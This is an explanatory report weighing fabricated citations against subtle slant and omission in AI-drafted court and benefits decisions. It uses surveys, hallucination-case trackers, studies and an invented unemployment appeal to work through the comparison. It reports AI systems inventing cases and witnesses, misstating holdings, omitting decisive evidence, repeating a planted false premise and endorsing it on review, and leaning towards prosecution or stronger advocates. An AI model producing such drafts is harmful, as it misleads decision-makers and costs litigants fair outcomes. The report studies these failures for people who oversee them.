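# Confident Error and Subtle Slant in AI-Drafted Decisions: Which Does More Harm?

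## What an AI-drafted decision is, and the two ways it can mislead

An AI-drafted decision is a court ruling, benefits determination or similar judgement that a person makes with the help of text written by an AI system. A *draft* is any such text that the decision-maker reads, edits or signs, such as a summary of the evidence, a memo on the law or a complete proposed ruling. The *record* is the full set of filings, evidence and sources that the AI system worked from.

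A draft can mislead by confidently stating something false, such as citing a court case that does not exist. It can also mislead with true material if the choice and wording favour one side. Courts and agencies that use AI drafts keep a person in charge of the result, so the practical question is which problem does more harm after that person has reviewed the draft.

### From the record to the signature

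Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describes how Nevada uses AI to draft appeal decisions. A worker who disputes a benefits decision has a hearing over Zoom. An AI system developed with Google compares the transcript with relevant cases and with state and federal law, then produces a recommended decision. An appeals referee, the state employee who rules on the dispute, then verifies the findings and the law. AP (2026) reported that Nevada was rolling out the tool in March 2026, after disappointing accuracy had delayed it. An agency spokesperson told The Nevada Independent that human review can add 10 to 30 minutes to the process.

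In the British asylum system, the AI text comes earlier in the process and looks more modest. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers a pilot of a tool that summarises asylum interviews for the officials who decide claims. Alsherif and Deen (2026) report in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a critical briefing from the campaign organisation Open Rights Group and SOAS University of London, that the full rollout came in April 2026. They object that a tool that generates new text can filter out or omit facts that matter to the decision. The minister Alex Norris said in answer to a question on this that officials cannot use the tool to decide a claim and that it is only an aid, according to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026). Both points can be true, because an official who reads the summary instead of the transcript still decides the claim,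 but does so based on whatever the summary contains.

Some judges try to avoid this problem by deciding first. *Judges increasingly using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026) reports that three judges told the Washington Post they reach their own decision before having AI write a ruling for them to edit. One of them, the Texas federal judge Xavier Rodriguez, also uses AI before hearings to build a timeline of the case and the parties' claims. Deciding first limits how much a drafted ruling can affect the outcome, but it doesn't protect against a misleading AI summary that the judge read before deciding.

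Rodriguez has also published a detailed test of the whole process from trial record to draft ruling. *Judging AI* (Rodriguez, 2025) describes a voting-rights trial he presided over, with about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. After publishing his own ruling on the claim, he asked a document-review tool called Merlin to write a ruling on it. Merlin, then running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced 1,685 document summaries and used them to write a 12-page narrative, which could not include anything the summaries had left out. Only two or three of the pages were relevant, and some of the rest concerned parties who had already left the case.

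A more specific prompt produced ten pages that impressed Rodriguez, full of concrete and accurate examples. But the prompt was a request for conclusions "showing how" the disputed law had limited the plaintiffs' speech and for examples of witnesses who found the law confusing, with no request for evidence pointing the other way. This did not affect his ruling, which he had already made. A judge who typed the same request before making up her mind would get a one-sided list of true facts, and a better model would not necessarily fix that, because her request was itself one-sided.

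### How many judges use AI

In December 2025, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 502 judges from the 1,738 active US federal judges in their study population (*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, 2026). Of the 112 who answered, 61.6% had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, and 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Linna told Northwestern Engineering that, as far as the team knows, no earlier study of federal judges' AI use had a random sample (*Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*).

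The survey drew a random sample of judges, but only 22.3% of them replied, and those with a strong interest in AI or a strong dislike of it may have been more likely to do so. The margin of error of about nine percentage points accounts for chance in the sampling but not for this possible bias. Response rates also ranged from 33.7% among bankruptcy judges to 11.8% among appeals judges, only six of whom took part.

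Of the 110 federal judges who answered a question about which tasks they used AI for, 30.0% used it for legal research and 15.5% for reviewing documents. Only 4.5% used it to inform decisions, and 1.8% (two judges) to draft documents filed in cases. A broader category, which includes summaries, timelines and other help with reading the record, comes to 31.8%. For now, federal judges seem to get AI text mostly as material to read, and much less often as a draft ruling to sign.

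These answers probably understate AI use. About half of the judges (51%) said they do not use AI in their work, yet only 38.4% had answered "never" for every tool on the list. Fifteen judges account for the gap, and three of them had reported weekly use a few questions earlier. Jaitley and colleagues attribute this to oversight, infrequent use or both. Judges also reported others in their chambers using AI for research (39.8%) more often than they reported doing so themselves, and a few admitted they did not know what their staff were doing.

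In Reason's *Signs of AI Authorship in Federal Appellate Opinions* (2026), the lawyer Josh Morrow tested the text of rulings instead of relying on self-reports. He ran about 2,250 published federal appeals court opinions from January to early August 2026 through the AI-detection tool Pangram. More than 50, or a little over 2%, showed signs of AI writing. The flagged share of the text in those opinions ranged from under 1% to more than half, but was mostly near the low end. Pangram flagged none of the roughly 300 opinions from January 2022, so judges' stiff prose is unlikely to explain the result. The method can't detect when a judge relies on an AI summary but writes the opinion unaided.

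### Fabrication, misstatement, omission and slant

A *confident error* is a false statement presented as fact. It is either a *fabrication* about something that does not exist (such as an invented case, quotation or party) or a *misstatement* about something real (such as a false account of what a case held).

An *omission* is a fact or argument in the record that bears on the decision but is missing from the draft. *Slant* is selection, order, wording or level of certainty that favours one side, even though someone could defend each sentence. Omissions make a draft slanted when they fall mainly on one party, but a draft that leaves out useful facts on both sides is only incomplete.

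This report uses "slant" because the more familiar word, "bias", has too many meanings. *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice* (Emory and Grossman, 2026) separates a system's useful tendency towards the intended output from statistical error, and both of these from unfair treatment of protected groups. Slant is a property of a single draft. A tool could favour the employer in one draft and the worker in the next, show no bias on average, and still mislead the referee both times.

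A draft can also be slanted without anyone intending it. In Rodriguez's trial, the two sides disagreed about which legal standard applied, and Merlin used the plaintiffs' standard. Rodriguez had applied the same one, but he suspects, though he did not test it, that Merlin used it simply because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs. If he is right, one side can tilt a draft just by filing more than the other.

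### One dispute, three drafts

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. Dana Reyes has lost her job and is appealing a refusal of unemployment benefits. In her state a worker dismissed for misconduct gets nothing, and an absence is misconduct if the worker gave no notice or had no good reason. The appeal turns on her last absence. The record contains ten facts:

1. Reyes worked at a warehouse for six years.
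2. The warehouse's policy allows dismissal after two absences without notice in a year.
3. Reyes signed the policy.
4. She missed a shift on 3 March without notice and received a written warning.
5. She missed another shift on 14 May.
6. Her supervisor testified that he did not think he had heard from her that morning.
7. Her phone bill lists a four-minute call to the warehouse's front desk twenty minutes before the 14 May shift.
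8. A hospital form records her son's emergency admission at 3 a.m. that day.
9. The warehouse dismissed her on 16 May.
10. The state agency refused her benefits, citing misconduct.

A neutral summary could run like this:

> The warehouse dismissed Reyes, an employee of six years, on 16 May after she missed shifts on 3 March and 14 May. She had signed a policy that allows dismissal after two absences without notice in a year, and had received a written warning for missing the March shift without notice. Her supervisor did not think he had heard from her on the morning of 14 May. Her phone bill lists a four-minute call to the front desk twenty minutes before that shift, and a hospital form records her son's emergency admission at 3 a.m. The agency refused benefits, citing misconduct.

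The fabricated version keeps all of this and adds one sentence:

> In *Tolland v. Brackwater Freight* (2014), the state's supreme court held that a second absence within a year is misconduct, whatever the reason and whether or not the worker gave notice.

No such case exists. A referee who believes it is real will rule against Reyes, even though the phone bill and the hospital form are still on the page in front of her.

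The slanted version contains no false sentence:

> The warehouse dismissed Reyes, an employee of six years, on 16 May after she missed shifts on 3 March and 14 May. She had signed a policy that allows dismissal after two absences without notice in a year, and had already received a written warning. Her supervisor did not hear from her on the morning of 14 May. The agency refused benefits, citing misconduct.

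Suppose the front desk took Reyes's call and never passed the message on. Then the sentence about the supervisor is true, although he said only that he did not *think* he had heard from her. Most readers will conclude that she never called. The draft omits her two best facts, the phone call and the hospital admission.

### What a reviewer has to do to find each error

The referee can catch the fabrication by searching for *Tolland* in a case database and finding nothing. The search takes a minute and requires no knowledge of the rest of the file.

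The same habit helps her much less with the slanted version. She can check the policy, the signature, the warning and the dates, and all of them are accurate. If she opens the transcript at the supervisor's testimony, she may notice that the draft dropped "did not think", so a careful sentence-by-sentence check can catch the inflated certainty. It can't catch the missing phone bill, because the draft contains no sentence about it. To find that, she has to search the record for what the draft left out, or compare the draft with a *fact sheet*, a list of the facts and arguments in the record, made by someone who had not yet read the draft.

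For human review, the most important distinction is between errors a reviewer can find by checking one sentence against one source and errors that can be found only by comparing the draft with the whole record. Checking sentences takes more work as the draft gets longer, but the work of finding omissions grows with the length of the record. Reyes's file has ten facts, so a full comparison takes little work. Rodriguez had a 12-page draft and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. He cites a common estimate that an experienced lawyer or paralegal summarises about 25 pages of deposition testimony an hour. At that pace, the transcript alone would take some 200 hours.

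Software helps mainly with the easier task of checking a draft's statements against their sources. Merlin attaches links to the supporting testimony, and Clearbrief, which Rodriguez also tried, scores how well a cited source supports a sentence. His staff found extra detail by following links wherever a summary seemed shallow. That works when the reviewer senses a gap, but the slanted summary of Reyes's case reads as complete.

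A false statement can require either kind of checking. If the draft had said "Reyes offered no evidence that she called", that would have been a confident error, but a reviewer would still have to search the record to refute it.

Fabrications are not always obvious either. One judge told Jaitley and colleagues about a clerk who tried an AI memo and found that 10 of its 11 cited cases were fake, which is hard to miss once anyone checks. Another had heard from a colleague whose AI summary of a transcript included a witness who never testified. Searching a case database would not reveal that error, and an invented witness among eighty real ones looks like the rest. Federal judges have also issued rulings containing fabricated authorities.

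Misstatements of real cases fall between the two kinds of checking. Suppose *Tolland* did exist, but held only that a second absence *without notice* is misconduct. A search for the name would find the case, and a hurried referee might stop there. To find the error, she would have to read enough of the opinion to see what the court decided, which takes legal judgement as well as time. Jaitley and colleagues note that research tools with access to real case databases can reduce the risk of fake citations, but that errors such as a wrong summary of a holding are harder to eliminate. If they are right, then as tools improve, a larger share of the remaining errors will be ones that a quick search cannot catch.

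### From an error to a wrong outcome

An error in a draft does not harm Reyes unless several other things also go wrong. For any one type of error, the chain looks like this:

> expected wrong outcomes per draft = how often the error occurs × how often reviewers miss it × how often a missed error changes the outcome × how often the wrong outcome stands

The error's frequency is the share of drafts that contain it. This depends on the AI system, the record and, as Rodriguez's second prompt suggests, what the user asked for.

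How often reviewers miss an error depends on how hard it is to find and on whether anyone looks. One federal judge with thousands of pending cases told Jaitley and colleagues that he or she was unlikely to uncover hallucinated cases in lawyers' briefs unless opposing counsel pointed them out. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own check would have shown it to be wrong, raises the miss rate. Researchers can measure that rate with a *planted-error study*, in which they insert known errors into drafts and count the ones reviewers find. They also need to count *false alarms*, or flags on drafts that contain no error, because a reviewer could catch every planted error by flagging every draft.

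Many missed errors don't change the result, as when a draft cites a fake case for a rule that real cases also support. Slant influences decisions through the *framing effect*, a change in a person's decision caused by how the same information is presented, and by leaving out facts that would have mattered. Either misleading draft could make Reyes lose the appeal, but leaving out a single fact in a lopsided dispute might make no difference.

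The last factor is how often the wrong outcome survives later review. In Nevada a district court cannot substitute its own judgement for the appeal referee's, as *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) points out. A referee who wrongly finds that Reyes gave no notice may therefore make a mistake that is hard to undo.

The chain counts only wrong outcomes. It leaves out how serious each one is and any damage to a court's standing when the outcome was right. One judge in the survey would have seriously considered resigning after publishing an opinion with hallucinated citations, presumably even if the ruling had been correct.

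The multiplication is exact if each factor describes only the cases that got past the previous one. Anyone who takes the miss rate from one experiment and the effect on decisions from another assumes the factors are independent, which they may not be. A long record probably makes omissions more common and a full check less likely, in which case multiplying the averages understates the harm. But if reviewers tend to catch the errors that would have decided the case and let trivial ones through, it overstates the harm.

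## Three views on which error is the greater danger

People who worry about AI drafts tend to disagree about which factor in this chain matters most. Some judges and lawyers think slant does more harm, because reviewers are so unlikely to notice it. Others worry most about confident error, since fabricated cases have already appeared in signed rulings. Still others note that people also make errors and show slant, so they would ask whether a court decides better with AI drafts than without them. Few people have compared the dangers directly, and some hold more than one of these views.

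### The case that slant is worse

In a June 2026 speech on judicial independence, Dame Victoria Sharp, who heads the King's Bench Division of the High Court in England and Wales, said the danger of AI goes beyond crude mistakes to an "attractive formulation which subtly narrows the judge's own analysis" (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Without Fear or Favour*, 2026). She accepted that judges may properly use AI to summarise or translate material, with safeguards. But she said judicial independence includes freedom from hidden influences that shape the answer before the judge has finished reasoning.

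Practising lawyers and the people who sell them software make the simpler point that some errors are harder to spot than others. In a 2026 Law Society Gazette feature by Joanna Goodman, David Howorth of the contract-software company Avvoka calls fake citations the most obvious kind of AI error, because "a cited rule either exists or it doesn't". He thinks a real, plausible clause that is wrong for the job is harder to spot. Alex Smith of iManage, another legal software company, adds that a lawyer can't tell what an AI tool has left out without going back to the source.

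The legal technology writer Dennis Kennedy, in *The Expanding Minefield of Legal AI*, goes further and argues that a focus on fake cases misses the real threat. He says a draft that reads well can still blur distinctions that matter in law, so that a business risk sounds the same as a legal one. It can also drift over repeated prompts, with every step looking reasonable, until the text no longer matches the facts.

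The Reyes appeal illustrates drift. The slanted summary had already made her supervisor's testimony sound firmer by reporting it as "did not hear from her". One more edit for brevity could turn that into "she did not call", which is a confident error. A reviewer who ignores slant may therefore be letting confident errors form.

All this shows that slant is harder to find for a reviewer who looks, but real reviewers may not look. If nobody runs the one-minute search that would expose a fabrication, it is as well hidden as an omission. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* attributes the run of fake citations to people who trust AI's work instead of checking it. The lawyer Ed Folsom notes that bogus citations often get past several layers of lawyers. In one case in Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents*, a lawyer accused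 her opponent of incompetence for failing to find cases that her own AI had invented.

In court, the party hurt by an omission also has a reason to challenge it. Reyes knows about her phone bill and will notice if the decision ignores it. But she can only object to text she sees. If the referee reads a one-sided summary in private and then writes her own decision, Reyes may never learn why the phone bill carried so little weight.

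Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman argue in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that AI may mislead even careful judges, because seeing any single answer, even a random one, can anchor a judge's thinking, and mistakes in AI text may be hard to notice. They also suspect that judges turn to AI when a case is hard. Their example is Kevin Newsom, a US appeals judge who spent hours thinking and searched dictionaries without success before asking chatbots whether "landscaping" covers an in-ground trampoline.

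If Nielsen and colleagues are right, judges rely on AI text most when they are least sure and have the least to check it against. In a close case, a small push can change the result. Nielsen and colleagues call this a hypothesis. They support it with studies of trip planning and child-welfare work, in which people leaned on AI more when they were uncertain, but they have no data on judges. They also don't rank slant above fabrication, and their argument covers any misleading answer, including a plainly false one.

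Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, comes closer to ranking the two errors. She told Axios (*May (A)I approach the bench?*, 2026) that an outsized focus on hallucinations could distract from issues such as bias and access to justice. But she was speaking of bias in general, which covers more than one-sided wording in a draft.

### Do better models make reviewers less watchful?

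Another argument for putting slant first is that the problem may grow as AI improves. In *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing*, the doctors Matsubara, Matsubara and Kotani (2026) call it a paradox that better AI may make fewer obvious errors but more that readers miss.

The doctors gave ChatGPT-5 six bullet points for a short article on placenta percreta, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. In the sixth, they set a trap by arguing from a new theory of the condition and from advances in surgery that patients no longer always need a specialist centre. ChatGPT wrote a readable article with nine appropriate references and repeated the claim that well-prepared second-tier hospitals could achieve good outcomes. The doctors say that surgery in such hospitals could be devastating. When they asked ChatGPT to check the article, it pointed out that the text covered only well-prepared hospitals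 and judged this consistent with current thinking.

In a second test, on high cholesterol, ChatGPT recommended "patience rather than urgency" and did not mention the inherited form of the condition, which affects one person in 300 to 500 and needs early, intensive treatment. This resembles the slanted summary of Reyes's case, because the advice suits most patients but omits the fact that matters to those with the inherited form.

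The tests show that a draft with clean references can still be dangerous, but not that readers miss more errors as AI improves, because Matsubara and colleagues didn't test readers or compare the results with an older model's. They also planted the false premise themselves, and the claim about hospitals is a misstatement, not slant.

The argument about watchfulness needs some arithmetic, because the first two factors in the chain change at once. Suppose a new model makes fabrications five times rarer and leaves slant as common as before, while reviewers relax. These numbers are only an illustration:

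| Error and model | Drafts with the error | Share that reviewers miss | Missed errors per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication, old model | 10% | 20% | 20 |
| Fabrication, new model | 2% | 60% | 12 |
| Slant, old model | 10% | 90% | 90 |
| Slant, new model | 10% | 100% | 100 |

If reviewers had stayed equally alert, the new model would have left only four missed fabrications per 1,000 drafts. Because they became less watchful, it left 12. Their reduced alertness increased missed slant by a much smaller proportion, because they were already missing nearly all of it. So if slant is as hard to catch as its critics believe, complacency cannot make reviewers miss much more of it, and complacency matters most for errors that an alert reviewer would have caught. Slant still accounts for more of the remaining errors, mainly because fabrications have become rarer.

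That last step assumes that better models fabricate less. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) reports no steady decline in invented citations across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and GPT-5.1 invented them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Newer models also cited more obscure cases, which are harder to verify. GPT-5.1 is now about a year old, so the finding may not apply to current models, but it shows that models can improve in general ability without inventing fewer citations.

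Good prose may be enough to make a reader less careful, even when a judgment gets the law wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) describes a test in which AI models wrote judgments for the qualifying exam of Poland's National Board of Appeal. Every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions, yet the judgments were so polished that the expert jury at first thought them legally valid. The jury eventually realized they were not, but a referee with a full hearing list might have accepted them without checking further.

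### One model, many cases

A model that tends to favour employers could affect every court that uses it, while a law clerk with the same tendency affects the cases in one judge's chambers. Sharp warned that standardised prompts and summaries could gradually lead to standardised outcomes, driven by a few commercial systems whose owners can update them without the courts noticing.

Slaw's *Resisting the Echo Chamber*, a column on judgment writing in Canada, extends the worry to how the law develops. The columnist cites research in which essays from different AI models converged on a smaller set of arguments than human essays. Common law develops partly because judges reason in different ways, so judges who all start from similar AI text may stop finding some lines of reasoning. The columnist thinks this calls for more vigilance than fake cases do, because the change would be slow and hard to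 see.

Shared tools could also make opposing lawyers less likely to catch an AI's errors or slant. Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* describes a Westlaw product marketed as giving lawyers the same analysis of both sides' briefs that judges can see. If the analysis misses an argument, the judge and both parties might miss it too. A slant in a shared tool could also be deliberate. An article in Lawfare points out that AI companies can shift a model's answers with hidden instructions and filters.

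The best evidence of a shared lean in legal drafting comes from Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo's *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026). They took 20 real police reports on shoplifting and drug offences and made a second version of each with a clear legal flaw, such as unconstitutional police conduct. They varied the suspect's race and name and asked ChatGPT for memos from either a prosecutor's or a defence lawyer's perspective. Across more than 140,000 memos, ChatGPT consistently recommended prosecution over dismissal or diversion (a programme in place of a trial), even in the flawed cases and even when writing for the defence.

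The researchers had expected racial bias but found little, so a standard fairness test comparing Black and white suspects would have missed the problem. But they used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now several generations old. They suggest that newer models may have subtler slants in place of this blunt one, for example by responding to the race a name implies. That is plausible, but their experiment couldn't test it.

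A model can also lean towards the party with the stronger advocate. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) reports an experiment with the computer scientist David Lillis on appeal cases that had split real judges in Ireland, England and Wales, and the United States. Four AI models of varying quality wrote the arguments for each side, and 20 models or set-ups acted as judge. The advocates were assigned at random over 24,000 runs, so the stronger ones did not get better cases. The stronger advocate typically won 58% to 71% of the time, and the strongest beat the weakest in 63% to more than 90% of cases, depending on the judge model.

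If AI summaries of briefs behave the same way, they will tend to favour whoever can afford the better lawyer, whatever the subject of the case. Suttle cautions that the experiment did not include human judges, so nobody knows whether they are any harder to sway.

Other evidence suggests that AI errors scatter in different directions. National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) reports on 12,000 tests and finds that inconsistent output is common in current systems. In its example, two associates ask their firm's AI tool about the same non-compete clause and get opposite conclusions. Nielsen and colleagues repeated the trampoline question from Newsom's opinion and found that Google's answer had changed direction when Gemini replaced Bard, three months before the opinion came out.

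These findings are compatible with a shared lean, because a draft's slant can have two parts:

> slant in one draft = lean shared by all drafts + variation particular to that draft

Over many cases the variation between drafts tends to cancel out, leaving the lean they share. If the variation is independent from draft to draft, its average shrinks with the square root of the number of drafts, so over 10,000 drafts it is about a hundredth of the typical variation in a single draft. A tool can therefore give two associates opposite answers and still favour employers on the whole.

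Whether a shared lean does more harm is a separate question. Suppose AI drafts cause 40 of 1,000 benefits appeals to be decided wrongly. If the errors are spread evenly, about 20 workers and about 20 employers lose appeals they should have won. If the errors all lean against workers, the total is still 40, but workers bear all of them.

A second opinion from the same model may expose a random error but will probably repeat a shared lean. Rulings with a shared lean can also feed into later AI drafts, a loop that Kennedy describes as a model eating its own homework. But an auditor with enough cases can detect a shared lean statistically, and one change to the model might fix it everywhere, whereas scattered errors have to be found one at a time.

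Confident errors can also repeat. A model that misstates what a leading case held could do so in every draft that cites the case. And slant that comes from the user's prompt, as it seems to have in Rodriguez's voting-rights test, won't always repeat in the same direction. Repetition is a reason to treat slant as the greater danger only if the slant comes from the model and persists across prompts, users and versions.

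### The case that confident error is worse

The view that confident error is the greater danger has fewer declared supporters. Many judges sanction lawyers for fake citations, but punishing an error doesn't mean ranking it above slant. Scott Schlegel, an appeals judge in Louisiana, comes closest to making the argument in *Judges Using AI Wrongly Is Not Just a Problem*, which responds to two incidents. In one, a Georgia trial judge cited non-existent cases in a divorce ruling, which an appeals court reversed. In the other, a federal judge withdrew an opinion after a lawyer flagged made-up quotations. Schlegel reasons that the damage from a lawyer's misuse of AI usually ends with the case, while a judge's ruling becomes law and can affect later cases. He writes that courts lose their legitimacy if the public comes to think that opinions are full of fake law.

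He doesn't discuss slant, and a slanted ruling becomes law just as surely as a confidently wrong one. Anyone who considers confident error the greater danger has to add a reason that distinguishes it from slant.

One possible reason to consider confident error the greater danger is that it has demonstrably caused harm. By April 2026, one tracker had recorded 1,345 incidents in which courts had identified fabricated citations, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025). They involved 509 lawyers, 803 people representing themselves and 16 judges. There is no comparable list of rulings that went wrong because an AI summary left out the losing side's best evidence.

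Only about 1% of the incidents involve judges. The lack of a similar list for slant proves little, because a tracker can include only what someone noticed and so will favour errors that are easy to notice. But anyone who treats the lack of documented harm as a sign that slant is hard to detect has made the claim impossible to refute. The fair response is to plant slant in drafts and see whether reviewers find it and whether it changes their decisions.

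Confident errors may also be more likely to decide a case on their own, as the invented *Tolland* ruling would in the Reyes appeal. A slanted summary usually influences the decision by making one side's case look stronger and the other's weaker.

*TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test of AI models on judicial tasks, includes a case in which models accepted different flawed summaries of the same Korean Supreme Court decision. The Court had held a mortgage contract void because one party lacked the capacity to make decisions, and it had rejected the lower court's reasoning. One summary wrongly described the Court as upholding that reasoning and treated capacity as something like an IQ threshold. Another gave the correct result but omitted the Court's rebuttal of the lower court. A judge who relied on the false summary would take the law to be the opposite of what the Court held, while one who relied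 on the incomplete summary would at least reach the right conclusion.

The example also weakens the idea that confident errors are crude, since the false summary used concepts that appear in real disputes about capacity. But it compares a serious misstatement with a fairly mild omission. Leaving out Reyes's phone bill could decide her appeal just as inventing *Tolland* would. Which kind of error is more often decisive depends on how many errors of each kind are serious and how many are trivial in real drafts.

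Fake citations also do harm that doesn't depend on the outcome of a case. After a plaintiff cited five non-existent cases, New York magistrate judge Lee Dunst wrote that he had to survey the law on AI misconduct instead of resolving a routine procedural matter, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. Axios reports that a federal judge in Mississippi cancelled a civil trial after both sides cited fake cases. Cronkite News (2025) quotes a warning that fake cases, if they become common and effective, will "erode trust in judicial orders".

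Those harms mostly come from lawyers' filings, which become public when a court deals with them. If a clerk finds a fake case in a judge's AI draft and deletes it, the court loses a few minutes and nobody outside hears about it. Fabrications damage trust when they get through review and are discovered later. Slant that gets through may never be discovered, which protects the court's reputation but doesn't help the losing party. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much weight to give public trust compared with the fairness of individual outcomes.

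Legal databases have begun to label fabrications. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a notice that Westlaw adds, within a day or two, to decisions that discuss suspected AI citations from the parties. The notice tells readers that the citations are not the court's own. Such a label can stop later readers from relying on a fake citation, but only if someone has spotted it. It is hard to imagine a similar label for an opinion that left out a good argument.

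### The case for comparing AI with people instead

Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, compares AI with human judges in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (2026). He predicts that dedicated programs will decide many routine cases as reliably as human judges, and much faster and more cheaply. He expects courts to use them at first only when the parties agree, and he wants human judges to make the final appellate decisions about people's basic rights. Vos doesn't discuss whether confident error or slant is worse, but on his approach either would count against AI only if it made AI's combination of speed, cost and reliability worse than that of today's courts.

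Sharp shares part of this view despite her warnings. The Crown Court in England and Wales had 80,203 open cases at the end of 2025, more than double the 2019 figure, and a decision that comes two years late harms people even if it is flawless. She said that it would be irresponsible not to use AI in these conditions.

Human work also sets a low standard in some areas. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025), discussing Newsom's opinion, points out that human lawyers "hallucinate" too, sometimes in good faith and sometimes on purpose. Folsom was dismayed to learn from *State v. Payne*, a case with bogus citations, that judges sometimes have prosecutors write the orders denying defence motions in homicide cases. It would be odd to reject an AI draft because it might be slanted but accept one written by one side's lawyer.

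AI may even be less partial in some respects. Suttle describes a study in which Posner and Saran found that GPT-4o applied precedent correctly and was swayed less by sympathy for the defendant than real judges were. Another Lawfare article describes a blinded study in which contract law professors preferred AI answers to those of their peers. A preference for AI text is weaker evidence than it looks, since Kennedy fears that smooth, persuasive writing will stop readers from checking. That Lawfare article recommends that courts run their own tests of leading models before using them widely in live cases.

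This approach requires comparing two groups of similar cases, decided with and without AI drafts under the same time pressure. The harm that AI adds is the difference in wrong outcomes between the groups. This baseline affects how the two errors compare, because even without AI, people often slant what they write but rarely invent cases. Folsom suspects that lawyers hardly ever made up cases before AI, since they had little to gain and were likely to be caught.

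Suppose, hypothetically, that 10% of human memos and 12% of AI drafts are slanted, while 0.1% of human memos and 2% of AI drafts contain an invented case. Slant is six times as common as fabrication in the AI drafts, but AI has added nearly as much fabrication (1.9 percentage points) as slant (2 points). Someone can therefore think slant is the bigger problem in courts and still think fabrication is the bigger problem with AI.

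The human rate of fabrication may be slightly above zero. Nielsen and colleagues mention an experiment in which hallucinated material appeared even in the work of law students who were told not to use AI, though some of them may have used it anyway.

Comparing AI with people is the right way to decide whether a court should adopt a tool, but it is less useful to a referee who already has one. She has perhaps half an hour for each draft and must choose between looking up citations and searching the record for missing evidence, so she needs to know which error is more likely to make someone lose a case. An overall improvement could also hide a new pattern of losses for one group. Browning (2025), in *The Dawn of the "AI Judge"?*, insists that the human judge always remains responsible, however good the technology, and if so, the judge still has to know where to look for errors.

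### What would settle the disagreement

The views can differ on each factor in the harm chain, and evidence could settle those differences at least in part. The direction of the errors is a fifth question on which they can differ.

1. *How often does each error occur in AI drafts, and how often in human ones?* The case for putting slant first gets stronger if new models fabricate less and slant as much as before. If human memos turn out to be equally slanted, AI is not adding much of that harm.

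2. *How often do reviewers miss each error when they work at normal speed?* It is not enough that a fake citation is easy to look up. Reviewers have to look it up, and go on doing so after a hundred drafts without a fake.

3. *How often does a missed error change the decision?* If experienced judges reach the same result from a neutral summary and a slanted one, slant matters less than its critics think. The same test applies to drafts with a fabricated case.

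4. *How often does the wrong outcome stand?* A fake citation gives the losing party something simple to show an appeals court. A one-sided account of the facts may not, especially where that court defers to the original decision-maker.

5. *Do errors that all lean one way matter more than the same number scattered at random?* Tests can show whether a lean persists across prompts, models and updates. They can't settle how much it matters that 40 workers lost instead of 20 workers and 20 employers. Someone who only counts wrong outcomes will see no difference, and someone who thinks courts owe both sides an equal chance will see a large one.

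## How often AI drafts invent, omit or slant

The best error counts for AI drafts come from medicine, where researchers can record a consultation and compare the AI's note with what was said. In most of these counts, omissions far outnumber false statements, but each false statement is more likely to be serious. For courts, there is a long list of fabrications that people caught, but no error rate. Researchers have measured slant as changes of tone and emphasis in summaries of news and product reviews, which is quite different from favouring one side in a lawsuit.

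### Fabrications that reach a court

The best-known list of fabrications is Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*. It covers decisions worldwide in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material made up by AI, usually fake citations. It held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 1,598 on 9 June, according to Goodman. By 10 October it held 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to an analysis by the legal data company Vaquill (2026). The database has grown by about five entries a day since mid-May, although some may concern older decisions.

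Nobody can turn this number into an error rate. A fabrication reaches the list only after several other things have happened:

> listed cases = filings written with AI × share containing a fabrication × share in which someone notices × share that a court discusses in a decision × share of those decisions that Charlotin finds

American entries involving a lawyer rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and reached 361 in 2026 by mid-October. Lawyers may be accidentally citing more invented cases, but they may also be using AI more, checking their opponents more or facing judges who are more willing to write about the problem. The entries can't be turned into an error rate because the number of filings made with AI is unknown. The 361 entries would be 3.6% of those filings if American lawyers had made 10,000 of them in 2026, but less than 0.04% if they had made a million.

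The count also depends on what its compiler includes. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate British collection, which reached 100 entries in October 2026 (Lee (2026), *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Charlotin's database had 59 British cases in June. The four months between the two counts explain part of the gap, but Lee also includes suspected and disputed incidents, and some false citations that may not involve AI.

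About 64% of Lee's entries involve people or companies without a lawyer, as do about 59% of the American entries in Charlotin's database. Lee warns that his figures do not show whether those with or without lawyers make more errors. People without lawyers may use AI more or check it less, but they may also face professional opponents who look up everything they cite.

These lists are an even poorer guide to the drafts that judges read. When a party files a document, its opponent has a reason to attack it. Alex Smith of iManage, quoted by Goodman, says AI errors in court tend to get caught for this reason, while an error in a contract can go unnoticed until something goes wrong. A summary that a judge reads in private is more like the contract, because neither side sees it.

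The lists also cannot show which tools are safest. Vaquill found that only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers name the tool. About half of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the appeals court said the risk remains even when the tool comes from a trusted legal publisher.

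### Error rates for legal tools

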